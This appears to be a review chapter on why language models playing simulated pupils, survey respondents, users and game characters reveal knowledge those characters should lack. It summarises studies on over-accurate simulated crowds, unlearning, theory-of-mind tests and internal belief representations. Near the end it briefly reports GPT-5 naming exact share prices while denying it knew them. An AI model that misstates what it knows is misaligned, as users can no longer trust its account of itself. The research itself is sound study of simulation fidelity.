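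Xu and colleagues examined 130 conversations in which people had found at least one departure from the pupil's assigned profile. Knowledge or methods that the pupil shouldn't have had accounted for 37% to 67% of the departures, depending on the lesson. In another 8% to 12%, the pupil noticed a mistake or learned from the teacher when it was supposed to stay at the same level. A real pupil might well do either, so these departures are more a failure to follow the rules of the exercise than a lack of realism. Because all 130 conversations contained a departure, the figures do not show how often a teacher would encounter one.

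Xu and colleagues then put the teacher's question from some of these cases to several models again, with and without the earlier conversation. In a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original pupil, departed from the profile in 61.7% of trials when given the question alone and in 70% to 90% when also given the conversation, depending on how they supplied it. In a science lesson, the rate rose from 21.6% to between 33% and 47%. A simulated pupil that passes a test of isolated questions may therefore still fail in a lesson. In conversation, GPT-5.5 departed from the profile slightly more often with high reasoning effort than without reasoning.

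More capable models generally did better in this test, whereas in the Norwegian reading tests they were further from real pupils. One reason may be that Xu and colleagues' profiles spelled out what the pupil could not do, while a prompt for "a typical fifth-grader" leaves the model to work that out. *The Imperfect Learner* (2025) provides some support for this explanation. When the prompt marked knowledge as unknown to the pupil, stronger models could play a pupil with such gaps, although the small model Qwen3-8B had a leakage rate of 51%. Xu and colleagues' comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.3-chat, though, because all the cases came from its own failures.

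### Accepting an answer with the right probability

A written profile works only if someone has decided in advance what the character knows. Kang and colleagues, who treat a pretrained model as a mixture of speakers, consider an appropriate level of knowledge one of the hardest human traits to reproduce. Pretrained models make many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people do. Having such a model imitate a less-educated speaker doesn't make it "unknow" what it learned from Wikipedia and books.

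Kang and colleagues propose adding a second model as a supervisor. The first model answers as the character, and the supervisor estimates the probability that someone with the character's background would know the fact or method in the answer. It then accepts the answer with that probability. Otherwise, it can tell the first model to try again without using that fact or method. Kang and colleagues are still exploring the idea and report no results.

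The second attempt matters a great deal. Suppose the first model is right 95% of the time, but only 30% of people like the character know the answer. The supervisor accepts 30% of the correct answers and all the wrong ones. If the first model simply tried again after every rejection, the share of correct answers among those accepted would be

(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 0.85

The character would be right 85% of the time instead of 30%, because the model would keep submitting the correct answer until the supervisor accepted it. The extra instruction is meant to prevent this, but it again relies on a model to ignore information it has. The system could avoid the repeated attempts by randomly deciding once whether the character knows the answer, as An and colleagues' program does for each piece of algebra. It would also have to store the result to keep later answers consistent.

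The supervisor also needs a good estimate of what people know, but the exam study suggests that models are poor at judging what students find hard. Results from real students could supply the probabilities for existing questions, but not for new ones, which exam boards most want to try out on simulated students.

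## Survey respondents who know too much

Pollsters, economists and companies also want to replace people with language models. They use synthetic respondents, characters that a model plays while answering a questionnaire. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea to Argyle and colleagues, who prompted a model with demographic descriptions and reproduced overall patterns in American political surveys. Sceptics soon replied that such answers can misrepresent a population and the differences within it.

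Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, wrote prompts of this kind describing 1,500 real poll respondents. One describes a 61-year-old white woman in Florida with a bachelor's degree and moderate views. The model has to choose the answer she would give to questions such as whether she approves of the president.

Her opinion depends on what she knows, even though that question doesn't test her knowledge. Someone who has never heard of a food additive can only judge it by its name, while someone who has read that it causes allergies will probably call it unsafe. If the model has read about the allergies, its respondent may rate the additive as if she had too, even when she is supposed to have never heard of it. Nobody would notice the error from her answer, because any rating is a possible opinion.

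### Crowds that are hardly ever wrong

The first clear sign of the problem came from questions that do have right answers. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, first released in 2022, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) simulated groups of people by varying little more than a title and surname, such as Ms. Olson or Mr. Wagner. In three classic experiments, the largest model they tried behaved much as people do. For example, its characters usually rejected very unfair offers in a bargaining game, even though this left them with nothing.

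The fourth experiment tested the wisdom of crowds. In 1907, Francis Galton reported on 787 guesses of the weight of an ox. The middle half of the guesses spread over 74 pounds, but the median was 9 pounds off. Aher and colleagues asked their simulated crowds ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. With OpenAI's text-davinci-003, on every question, most of the crowd gave exactly the right answer and the middle half of the answers had no spread. The same happened with ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most of these simulated people correctly gave the melting point of aluminium as 660 °C. Earlier models did not show this effect, which Aher and colleagues call a "hyper-accuracy distortion".

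They also asked GPT-4 for a story in which five-year-old Alice estimates how long a trip to the moon would take. Alice, who counts on her fingers and toes, correctly works out that driving 238,900 miles at 60 miles per hour takes about 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, compared survey answers from Europeans over 50 with answers from simulations of them. One question asked how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest. When the prompt described people by seven traits such as age, income and education, nearly all of the simulated respondents gave the right answer, €2,420. About 58% of them would have had to change their answers to match the real distribution, so only around 40% of the real people can have been right. In Camerer and colleagues' formula, this is a w of almost 1.

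A longer prompt, with each person's answers to about 175 other survey questions, reduced the mismatch from 58% to 37%. Some simulated respondents now made the common mistake of adding €200 twice, which gives €2,400. But real participants also gave stranger wrong answers and said "don't know", and the simulated ones still didn't reproduce those responses. Garzón and colleagues mainly used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, because the survey's privacy rules didn't allow cloud models.

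### Where the "don't know" answers went

"Don't know" was also missing from Morris's poll, which asked whether to limit cities' power to pass zoning rules that prevent dense housing. The table compares the real sample's answers with simulated ones from GPT-4o-mini, which had done best of the OpenAI models he tried.

| Answer | Real people | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
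| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know or not sure | 29% | 0% |

Morris's prompt asked for the answer that was "most likely" for each person, so a model could fail to answer "don't know" even if it can play someone who doesn't know about zoning. Suppose a woman has a 45% chance of wanting to keep the rules, a 26% chance of wanting to limit them and a 29% chance of saying she doesn't know. Her most likely answer is to keep them. If everyone in the sample were like her, a perfect predictor would never answer "don't know", although 29% of people would.

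The same could be true of the question about interest. If €2,420 is the most common answer, it may also be the best single guess for almost everyone. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Garzón and colleagues also tested a random forest, a standard statistical model, trained on real answers to that question. Its mismatch with the real distribution was only 23%. Aher and colleagues' crowds are better evidence of excess knowledge, because each answer was a random draw from the language model's probabilities, so realistic probabilities would have produced a realistic spread.

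Models can also give overly uniform answers to questions that have no factual answer. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), Park, Schoenegger and Zhu asked GPT-3.5 several nuanced social-science questions many times and found almost no variation in its answers, which they call a "correct answer" effect. Uniform answers therefore don't by themselves show that the model is using a fact the respondent lacks.

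Even a much fuller description of a person may not stop the model from showing knowledge that the person lacks. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. These included 85 on cognitive abilities, so the prompt contained evidence of the person's own mistakes. The people and their "digital twins" then took part in 19 new studies. In the two studies with objectively correct answers, one of which covered fees and surcharges, the twins tended to show perfect knowledge, which Peng and colleagues compare to the curse of knowledge.

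Across all 19 studies, the twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. We would expect this if the twins know too much, since well-informed people differ least from a well-informed model. But it could also be because the model learned from more text by such people.

Another possible remedy is to tell the model to use only what its character would know. The *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, a supplement to a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues, describes a prompt that did this for political knowledge. The researchers kept the instruction because it helped prevent refusals, which does not show that the model followed it.

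### An invented twin for every item

Such an instruction is hard to test when the questions have no right answer. Lee and colleagues solved this problem by inventing a counterpart for each item. Their respondents denied knowing some items but went on to favour them in their ratings.

They began with obscure but real supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations, and invented similar names for each one. Psyllium husk, a plant fibre, became "Psyllyer humb". They discarded 697 of the 1,158 candidate names because at least one model in the study claimed to recognise them. This left 178 real items, each paired with an invented name. The public record was favourable for 88 of these items and unfavourable for 90, for instance because a chemical is hazardous.

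Three GPT-5.6 models and two Gemini 3.5 models rated the real items and the twins from 1 to 7, for a total of 145,560 ratings. Most of the characters they played knew little about the subject. In the main condition, the prompt said that the character had never heard of the item. If the models had kept their own knowledge out of the ratings and each twin was a fair match, a real item and its twin should have received about the same rating.

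Instead, the characters rated favourable real items an average of 0.32 points higher than those items' twins. All five models showed a gap, ranging from 0.19 to 0.41 points, and 72 of the 88 items scored above their twins. Without the ten items with the largest gaps, the average gap was still 0.23 points.

In two other conditions, the prompt didn't mention the item beforehand. Lee and colleagues asked the characters whether they knew the item, either before or after they rated it, and kept only the ratings from those who said no. The gap was 0.39 points when this question came before the rating and 0.47 when it came after.

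These effects are small compared with what happens when a character can use the knowledge openly. A character described as an expert rated favourable items at least 2.8 points above unfavourable ones. But adding respondents won't remove the error, because one model plays them all and errs in the same direction each time. A company that compared an obscure existing ingredient with a newly invented name could find a clear preference among a thousand simulated customers, even though none of them is supposed to have heard of either.

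### Familiarity and content

The gap could arise because the model recognises the name as real, or because it knows something good about the item. To separate familiarity from content, Lee and colleagues compared the gap for favourable items, d₊, with the gap for unfavourable ones, d₋. Familiarity should raise the ratings of both kinds, whereas content should raise one and lower the other. If both influences are equally strong for the two kinds of item, familiarity (F) and content (S) are

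F = (d₊ + d₋) / 2

S = (d₊ − d₋) / 2

For household chemicals, characters who had supposedly never heard of any of them rated the favourable ones 0.285 points above their twins and the unfavourable ones 0.565 points below. Therefore

F = (0.285 − 0.565) / 2 = −0.140

S = (0.285 + 0.565) / 2 = 0.425

Content clearly affects the ratings more than familiarity does. The negative value for familiarity would mean that characters trust a chemical slightly less because it is real. A simpler explanation is that bad news about a chemical affects its rating more than good news does, and the difference shows up in the formula as an effect of familiarity.

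The results vary widely between subjects.

| Subject | Favourable items minus twins | Unfavourable items minus twins | Familiarity (F) | Content (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | 0.29 | −0.57 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Food additives | 0.51 | −0.15 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Skincare | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Supplements | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Brands | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.57 | −0.06 |
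| Civic organisations | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

Characters rated companies above their invented twins, and the gap was larger for companies with a bad record than for those with a good one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the questions may explain this. Characters were asked how safe a chemical was to use around the home, but how likely they were to buy from a company, and only the safety question is directly about the fact on record. However, the researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and each subject had its own questions, so the subject itself could also be the cause.

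Averaged over all six subjects, the gap for unfavourable items was 0.08 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the model's knowledge of bad records lowers the ratings of household chemicals by more than half a point, so a researcher who checked only the average would wrongly conclude that this knowledge does not affect the answers.

### Whether real people would do the same

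Lee and colleagues did not ask any people to rate the items, and people might also prefer the real names. "Husk" is an ordinary English word, so someone who has never heard of psyllium can guess that its husk is a kind of plant fibre and probably good for digestion. They couldn't guess this from "humb", but guessing it from an ordinary word isn't a leak. People may also feel more comfortable with a name that sounds real.

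If odd-sounding twins caused the gap, it should be largest for the least plausible ones. Lee and colleagues divided the twins into four groups by plausibility. The gap was 0.29 to 0.70 points in every group and wasn't concentrated in the least plausible one. A general preference for real names also can't explain the result for household chemicals, because it would have raised the ratings of hazardous ones too.

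But a name can also suggest whether something is good or bad. When the models rated the invented names without playing anyone, the twins of favourable items scored 0.79 points higher than the twins of unfavourable ones. The original names may give an even stronger impression of safety or danger, so a person could respond to one without knowing anything about the chemical.

Misleading names would help to settle this. Potassium ferrocyanide sounds like a poison, but many countries permit it as an additive in table salt. Someone judging by the name should distrust it, so a model that plays a character who has never heard of it and rates it as safe is probably using its own knowledge.

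The more direct solution is to have people who don't recognise the items rate both names. If they preferred the favourable real items by 0.20 points, the models' excess would be only 0.12, but if they distrusted real chemical names, the excess could be larger than 0.32. Until someone runs this comparison, the household chemicals are the study's best evidence of leakage, because their ratings followed the facts in both directions. The brands are the weakest evidence, because a liking for real names would explain their ratings equally well.

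### Knowing how the survey came out

Models can also have too much information about the survey itself. In *It Knew Too Much*, models answered a World Values Survey question about whether most people can be trusted. Their answers in different languages correlated strongly with the survey's known results for speakers of those languages. But the models also mentioned those results and the research on them without being asked. Small changes to the task could strengthen the correlation or practically eliminate it.

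Simulated survey respondents are less realistic when they know facts that few people know, such as that aluminium melts at 660 °C. Respondents who know the survey's published results, however, can make the simulation look more realistic, because their answers move towards the figures that researchers use to check them. Matching those figures shows that the model can reproduce a known result, but not that it would predict the answers to a question nobody has asked before.

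Peng and colleagues tested the digital twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong effect in a well-known experiment but none in a newly designed one. If they had been imitating how people choose, the effect should have appeared in both.

Polls suggest a similar difference. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, recall that simulated samples came within about four percentage points on frequently asked political questions. On the new zoning question, the simulated sample put the wrong side ahead. However, opinions on zoning follow party lines less closely than opinions on a president, so a model that remembered no polls might also do worse on zoning.

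### Making a model forget the inflation figures

Surveys of expected inflation offer a more direct test, because a researcher can try to remove the published figures from a model. Dalloul and Pfeifer did this in a study described in Towards Data Science's *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (2026). They compared five models with American surveys, including the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's survey of consumers. In 2020, the median consumer and the median respondent simulated by Llama 3.1 8B both expected inflation of about 3% over the following year. But the real answers ranged from about −25% to 27%, while 95% of the simulated ones fell within a two-percentage-point range.

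More varied characters did not widen the range, and neither did telling the model that it knew nothing after June 2018 or mustn't look up statistics. Dalloul and Pfeifer suspect that the models recall published inflation figures and survey averages. They therefore used unlearning, which is further training intended to remove selected information from a model's weights. They targeted the monthly consumer price index and the average expectations published by two surveys.

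They tried two methods. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the targeted figures less well, which is the reverse of normal training. Negative preference optimisation treats those figures as responses to avoid. In the New York survey, 44% of people gave an answer more than three points away from the most common one. The table shows how the simulated answers changed.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Gave the most common answer | More than three points away from it |
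|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 0% |
| After gradient ascent | 24% | 43% |
| After negative preference optimisation | 37% | 43% |

Both methods reproduce the spread of the real answers almost exactly, but this doesn't prove that the published figures caused the narrow range. To preserve the model's other abilities, both methods also trained it on individual-level survey data, which could have taught it how widely people's answers vary even if it forgot nothing. A copy trained only on that survey data would show how much the forgetting contributed.

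Simulated answers can vary widely and still be matched to the wrong people. In a second test, Dalloul and Pfeifer repeated an experiment with 30,000 simulated respondents, who stated their expectations, received a piece of information such as the central bank's 2% target, and then stated their expectations again. Respondents simulated by the original model and by the one trained with negative preference optimisation revised their expectations in practically the same way whatever the information was. Only those simulated by the model trained with gradient ascent responded differently to different information. In that model's largest group of respondents, 80% of the sample, four pieces of information about inflation and monetary policy lowered expectations by roughly as much as they had among real people. But its best-educated and richest respondents expected the highest inflation, the opposite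 of what the real survey found.

A model can also come close to the survey average without having seen the results. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-3.5-turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021, before inflation surged in Britain. The researchers gave it information and demographic descriptions like those of people in a Bank of England survey. Its answers followed the survey averages and official statistics over short horizons. The model could not have remembered the surge, so an accurate average is not always a sign of memory. However, its answers did not reflect a consistent account of how consumer prices behave.

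### Users who can already solve their problem

Companies also simulate the people who use their AI assistants. One model plays a user with a problem, another plays the assistant, and a score measures how well the assistant helped. *SimulatorArena* (2025) points out that the two must have different information, because an assistant that knew everything about the user's task could complete it without a conversation.

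A simulated user can also know too much. Suppose a simulated pupil asks for help with a competition problem that the model playing her could easily solve. If the tutor skips a step, she may follow the explanation anyway and thank the tutor for making it so clear, when a real pupil would have been lost. The evaluation would then favour tutors who give short, dense answers over those who explain each step.

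A simulated user can also reveal facts about its own situation too readily. In *LexPilot* (2026), a model plays a layperson who consults an AI lawyer about a civil case in China. A real client knows the facts of the case but may not realise that they matter, so a good lawyer has to ask. If the simulated client volunteers them, the lawyer has nothing left to find out. The researchers checked in 72 cases whether the client revealed additional facts when answering a question. Where possible, they also deleted the requested fact, together with anything that would give it away, and repeated the question to see whether the client admitted not knowing. Because the fact had been deleted, this second check tests whether the client invents an answer rather than whether it leaks one.

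*KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate record of what the simulated user understands. For each problem, a model lists the concepts in a reference answer and notes which ones depend on others. The simulated user starts out unaware of some concepts, struggling with others and familiar with the rest. She is not allowed to mention concepts she is unaware of, and should make realistic mistakes with those she struggles with. After each reply from the assistant, a model judges how well the reply explained each concept, and fixed rules then update the record. A good explanation moves the user up one level on that concept, but only if she understands the concepts it depends on and the reply doesn't overload her.

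The user's messages still depend on simulated ignorance. But the main score, how much the user learned, comes from the record, so mentioning a concept too early doesn't count as learning. An early mention can still distort the test, because an assistant that sees a novice use a technical term may assume she understands it and skip the explanation.

To check the method, Lee, Jin and colleagues collected 705 conversations between assistants and real people, whom they had sorted into novices, intermediates and advanced users. They looked at pairs of assistants or teaching styles that had clearly different results with people. The simulation gave the better result to the same one in 73% to 74% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It matched novices' results most closely, and did better than three simpler simulators that had no evolving record.

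The best assistant also depended on the user's level. Among nine models that Lee, Jin and colleagues tested with simulated users, DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro served advanced users best. A developer whose simulated novices know too much could therefore choose an assistant for beginners that is better suited to experts.

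## Why the knowledge gets through

A simulated novice who uses a technical term too early may fail for a different reason than a game character who repeats a conversation they couldn't have heard. There are at least five possible explanations for such failures. The model may not represent what the character believes. It may represent the belief but not apply it when it speaks or acts as the character. It may have learned to write characters from authors who know the whole story. Training for correct and helpful answers may make it favor the truth. Or the fact the character doesn't know may have so many consequences that an instruction to ignore it can't cover them all. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

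### Asking the model what the character believes

A model that does not represent a character's beliefs should fail when asked directly about them, and many small models do fail. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 open-weight models short passages in which someone moves an object while its owner is either present or away. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the old and new locations as the last word of a sentence about the owner. In only 14 models did these probabilities depend reliably on whether the owner had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people, and a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain in accuracy of about eight percentage points.

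The smallest models leaked the least in Zhang's game scenes, but they should have leaked the most if missing beliefs caused most leakage. Qwen3.5-9B was among the models that leaked the most, even though it almost always correctly identified what characters could perceive. It answered "no" in all 768 cases where an invented character could not hear, understand, see or read something, and "yes" in 751 of the 768 cases where the character could. Its characters still used the hidden facts at a rate of 85 points.

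### Mouldy crisps and a snake in a toolbox

The most detailed test of whether models apply such beliefs comes from Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. In one of their 1,147 two-sentence stories, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket checkout. The model answers three questions:

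- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- If she paid, was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that Mary can't see into a closed can. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators approved in every respect. The table shows the share of correct answers for six of the 21 models. Guessing would give 50%.

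| Model | What the character is aware of | What the character will do | Whether the action was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o nearly always recognised that a character was unaware, but predicted the character's behaviour no better than chance. Its judgements of the characters were far worse than chance because it usually judged them as if they had known.

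Reasoning step by step didn't reliably help. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box towards a community garden. The right answer was that the neighbour would offer to help carry it. GPT-4o instead predicted that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, would keep away and call animal control. Its reasoning didn't address whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

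Gu and colleagues then put the model's own answer about awareness back into the prompt as a reminder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgements. GPT-4o's rose from 49.5% to 82.8% on behaviour and from 15.3% to 42.2% on judgements. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had almost no effect. The reminder contained only what the model had already worked out, so the gains are strong evidence that models can infer a belief and then not use it.

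The test has two weaknesses. First, the character is always unaware, so a model that tends to say "no" does well on the first question. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on it, while the 3-billion-parameter version scored 62.1%. Zhang's questions avoid this problem because the right answer is "yes" half the time. Second, the word "reasonable" is ambiguous, since buying mouldy crisps is a bad choice even if Mary had no way of knowing. The question about what she will do isn't ambiguous in this way, so it is better evidence.

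The wording of a question can also affect whether a model considers what a character believes. Trott and colleagues found that models were more likely to name the object's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". People showed a difference of similar size. When a companion in a game asks what the mechanics said, the question lacks this cue because it doesn't mention what anyone thinks.

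### Beliefs inside the network

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, also looked for characters' beliefs in the internal activity of models. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A co-worker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. Each story was followed by a statement, in this case about what the pitcher contained. They trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. One set of probes was trained to detect whether the statement was true according to Noor, and another whether it was true according to an observer who knows everything.

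In the small model Mistral-7B, many attention heads revealed the observer's view. Most revealed nothing about Noor's view, but some in the middle layers revealed it with more than 80% accuracy. The model therefore had information about Noor's belief, even though it answered only 33% of questions about false beliefs correctly.

Because a probe can detect information that the model never uses, Zhu and colleagues also altered the activity of these heads. They pushed it in the direction that marks a statement as true for the character and false for the observer. Accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on questions about false beliefs, and from 30% to 41% on questions about what a mistaken character would do. Random changes had almost no effect. Strengthening the character's view alone didn't help either, but weakening the observer's view raised accuracy on beliefs to 49%. The model's knowledge of what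 really happened seems to have overridden the character's belief. The smaller gain for actions suggests that predicting what someone will do takes more than getting their belief right.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined how larger models, mainly Llama-3-70B, get such questions right. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes is in her container, the model says coffee. The researchers also ran a second story with the characters in reverse order and new drinks, for which the answer was tea. They then copied the model's activity from the second run, taken just before the answer, into the first.

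Copying the model's internal state from the second story into the original at a late layer changed the answer to tea, as expected. Copying it at a middle layer changed the answer to beer, which was wrong in both stories. The right drink in the second story was the one mentioned first, so the middle layer evidently held a pointer to the first drink rather than the drink itself. In the original story, the model followed that pointer to beer.

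A similar swap changed what the model said a character believed. If the story said that Bob and Carla could not observe each other, the model answered "unknown" when asked what one of them believed about the other's drink. Prakash and colleagues replaced the model's activity at that sentence with its activity from a story in which the characters could observe each other, and the model named the drink. These models keep track of who saw what, at least in simple stories where they answer correctly.

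*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) suggests how such a belief could go unused. The models in the study read that Anna believes a cup is blue and that it is really red. They complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". When the sentence is just "The cup is", they choose "red" at least 75% of the time. One part of the models' internal activity holds a colour, and another part, which the paper calls a router, selects whose version to read. Copying the router's activity from a text about someone's belief about another object switched the answer from red to blue in every test, without bringing in the other object's colour. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to zero.

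If role-play works the same way, a model may have a character's belief available but answer from reality by default, because nothing in the question indicates that it should use the belief. But Steele and colleagues tested only simple completions about an object's colour or material, in fairly small models, and did not test whether telling a model to be Anna makes it use her version of events. *Mechanist* (2026) reports the opposite interference, in which another person's conflicting belief can make a model answer wrongly about a fact it knows.

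### Deciding whether to tell a teammate

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested whether models can act on what others know. In a text game with two teams of two, the model reads who enters and leaves a room and what they put in its containers. It then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can tell or ask a player something, with a half-point penalty, or pass with no penalty.

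For example, suppose the model's teammate puts an apple in a bag and leaves, and an opponent replaces the apple with a ball. If the teammate will have to name the contents, the model should tell them about the ball. If the teammate's belief is still correct, the model should pass.

When several models answered without reasoning first, they correctly said whether the teammate knew the contents 95% of the time, and what a mistaken teammate believed 99.7% of the time. But when the right move depended on whether the teammate's belief was true or false, they chose it only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When given a list of what each player knew, they chose it 97% of the time. The models therefore understood the rules and could infer the beliefs, but often failed to combine the two. Their most common mistake was to give information to another player, sometimes even an opponent,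 when they should have passed. With reasoning, the best models made almost no mistakes.

The results were worse when the model's own player might have missed something. If the model's player left the room before the others, the contents might have changed, and the right move was to ask. Without reasoning, the models chose correctly only 53% of the time. Even when asked directly whether their own player knew the contents, they answered correctly only 61.5% of the time.

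This matters for role-play because the character is also "you". Zhang's questions about what the character could perceive were put to models outside the role, where they do well. A model that correctly says Mira can't hear Alex may be less able to recognise this while playing her. A missing belief may therefore still explain why the knowledge gets through in role-play, even for models that pass the test outside it.

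*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap between answering and acting. Seven models controlled agents that had to cooperate in a simulated house despite having different information. On the hard tasks, no model succeeded at the same task three times in a row, although the models correctly answered 45% of questions about one another's knowledge. This is weaker evidence because the hard tasks came from a process that deliberately built on earlier failures. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro succeeded in 39% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly.

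### Learning from authors who know everything

If a model applies a character's belief only when something prompts it to, it may have learned its all-knowing default from authors. Andreas argues that a model infers from a text what its writer believes. If so, a scene record that contains everyone's secrets would lead the model to infer a writer who knows them all.

This explanation predicts that models leak even without instruction tuning, and that they leak less when the text looks like it was written by someone with limited knowledge. It fits Zhang's finding that models leak nearly as much when they write openly as the scene's author. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered net use by 40 points in four models, which also fits. Examples indicate what sort of text the model is continuing, but they may also just reinforce the rule.

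Models could also get some predictions about Mary wrong because they follow the usual course of a plot, as they could with Mark and the injured person in the bushes. This explains the wrong judgements less well, because most models still blame Mary after the story has stated that she paid, when there is no plot left to predict.

### Training for correct and helpful answers

The pull towards the truth could also come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Aher and colleagues suspected this because newer models gave the exact melting point of aluminium when simulating crowds of people, and earlier models hadn't. If so, a base model, which has not had this training, should leak less knowledge than the assistant made from it.

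In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of base and post-trained models on data from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. In almost every pair, the base model gave a higher probability to the participants' actual responses. The differences were small, but they grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. They were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the human errors that base models have learned. Adding a participant's age, education and other details to the prompt made almost no difference to the predictions.

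These results concern how well models predict people in general, and most of the experiments didn't require the model to keep a secret. Assistant training also doesn't make every kind of simulation worse. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models simulate survey answers better when people disagree, whereas instruction-tuned models do better when people largely agree. In Trott and colleagues' study, instruction tuning did not significantly affect accuracy on false beliefs.

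Helpfulness may also lead a character to answer a companion's question too fully. The habit of sharing information even with opponents in Ackerman's game looks like an example. But when a user asks for a character with limited knowledge, the most helpful thing a model can do is keep to those limits.

### Facts with many consequences

A model that has to ignore the pandemic must also ignore what it did to office rents, airline shares and the date of the Tokyo Olympics. An instruction may stop the model from mentioning the pandemic without affecting all of these. Suppose a fact has 20 consequences that come up in a conversation, and the instruction blocks each of them 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that none gets through is

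0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If this explanation is right, models should be better at withholding a fact than what follows from it. Models pretending it was an earlier year failed far more often on the consequences of the changed facts than on the facts themselves. Survey respondents who denied knowing a chemical still rated it in line with its safety record.

However, a model may have learned the 2021 date of the Olympics as a separate fact, without deriving it from the pandemic. A better test would use conclusions that appear nowhere in the training data and vary the number of steps needed to reach them. This explanation also isn't needed for Zhang's scenes, where the location of a glove has few consequences and characters repeated the location itself.

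### Which explanations fit

Any account of leakage has to explain why models can recognise the limits of a character's knowledge and still exceed them, why the layout of a prompt matters, and why most of the proprietary models Zhang tested leak so little.

If a model correctly recognizes what a character doesn't know, that is evidence against the explanation that it fails to represent the character's beliefs, at least outside the role. We would expect this result if models infer beliefs but don't apply them. It is also compatible with the influence of authors and of assistant training, since a novelist knows what a character can't hear, and an assistant may recognize it too and still give the most informative answer.

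The effect of layout points the same way. Gemma-4-31B correctly stated what its characters could hear in at least 87% of scenes in each of Zhang's two main formats, but leaked heavily in only one. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible reason. In work by Bortoletto and colleagues, models' internal representations of the all-knowing view were fairly stable, while those of other people's beliefs changed with irrelevant details of the prompt. Authors' influence could also explain why layout matters, if some layouts look more like a story than others. In that case, models that learned from similar books should respond to similar layouts, but in Zhang's tests the detail that mattered differed from model to model.

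The proprietary models show that neither fiction nor assistant training makes leakage inevitable, since their developers use plenty of both. Models appear to be able to learn to act on another person's beliefs. In Ackerman's game, the newest models matched people at acting on what others knew even without reasoning, while those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. However, Zhang's scenes put the secret in the prompt, so the low leakage there is weak evidence about facts stored in the weights, where consequences are likely to matter more. GPT-5 still named exact share prices while denying that it knew them.

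The best-supported explanation for why models reveal secrets in the prompt is that they often fail to apply the character's beliefs, even when they can infer them. This explanation doesn't settle whether the all-knowing default comes from authors or from assistant training.

### An experiment to separate authors from assistant training

*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares base models with the assistants made from them on simulated opinions. The same design could settle this question, because the two explanations predict different patterns of leakage. Researchers could write Zhang's scenes as plain text for both kinds of model to continue. One version would read like a story told by an all-knowing narrator, and the other like a transcript, with the hidden speech in a separate log that the speaker never saw. The researchers would measure how much changing the hidden fact affects the probability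 that the character names it.

| Model and text | If authors are the cause | If assistant training is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, story | High | Low |
| Base model, transcript | Low | Low |
| Assistant, story | High | High |
| Assistant, transcript | Low | High |

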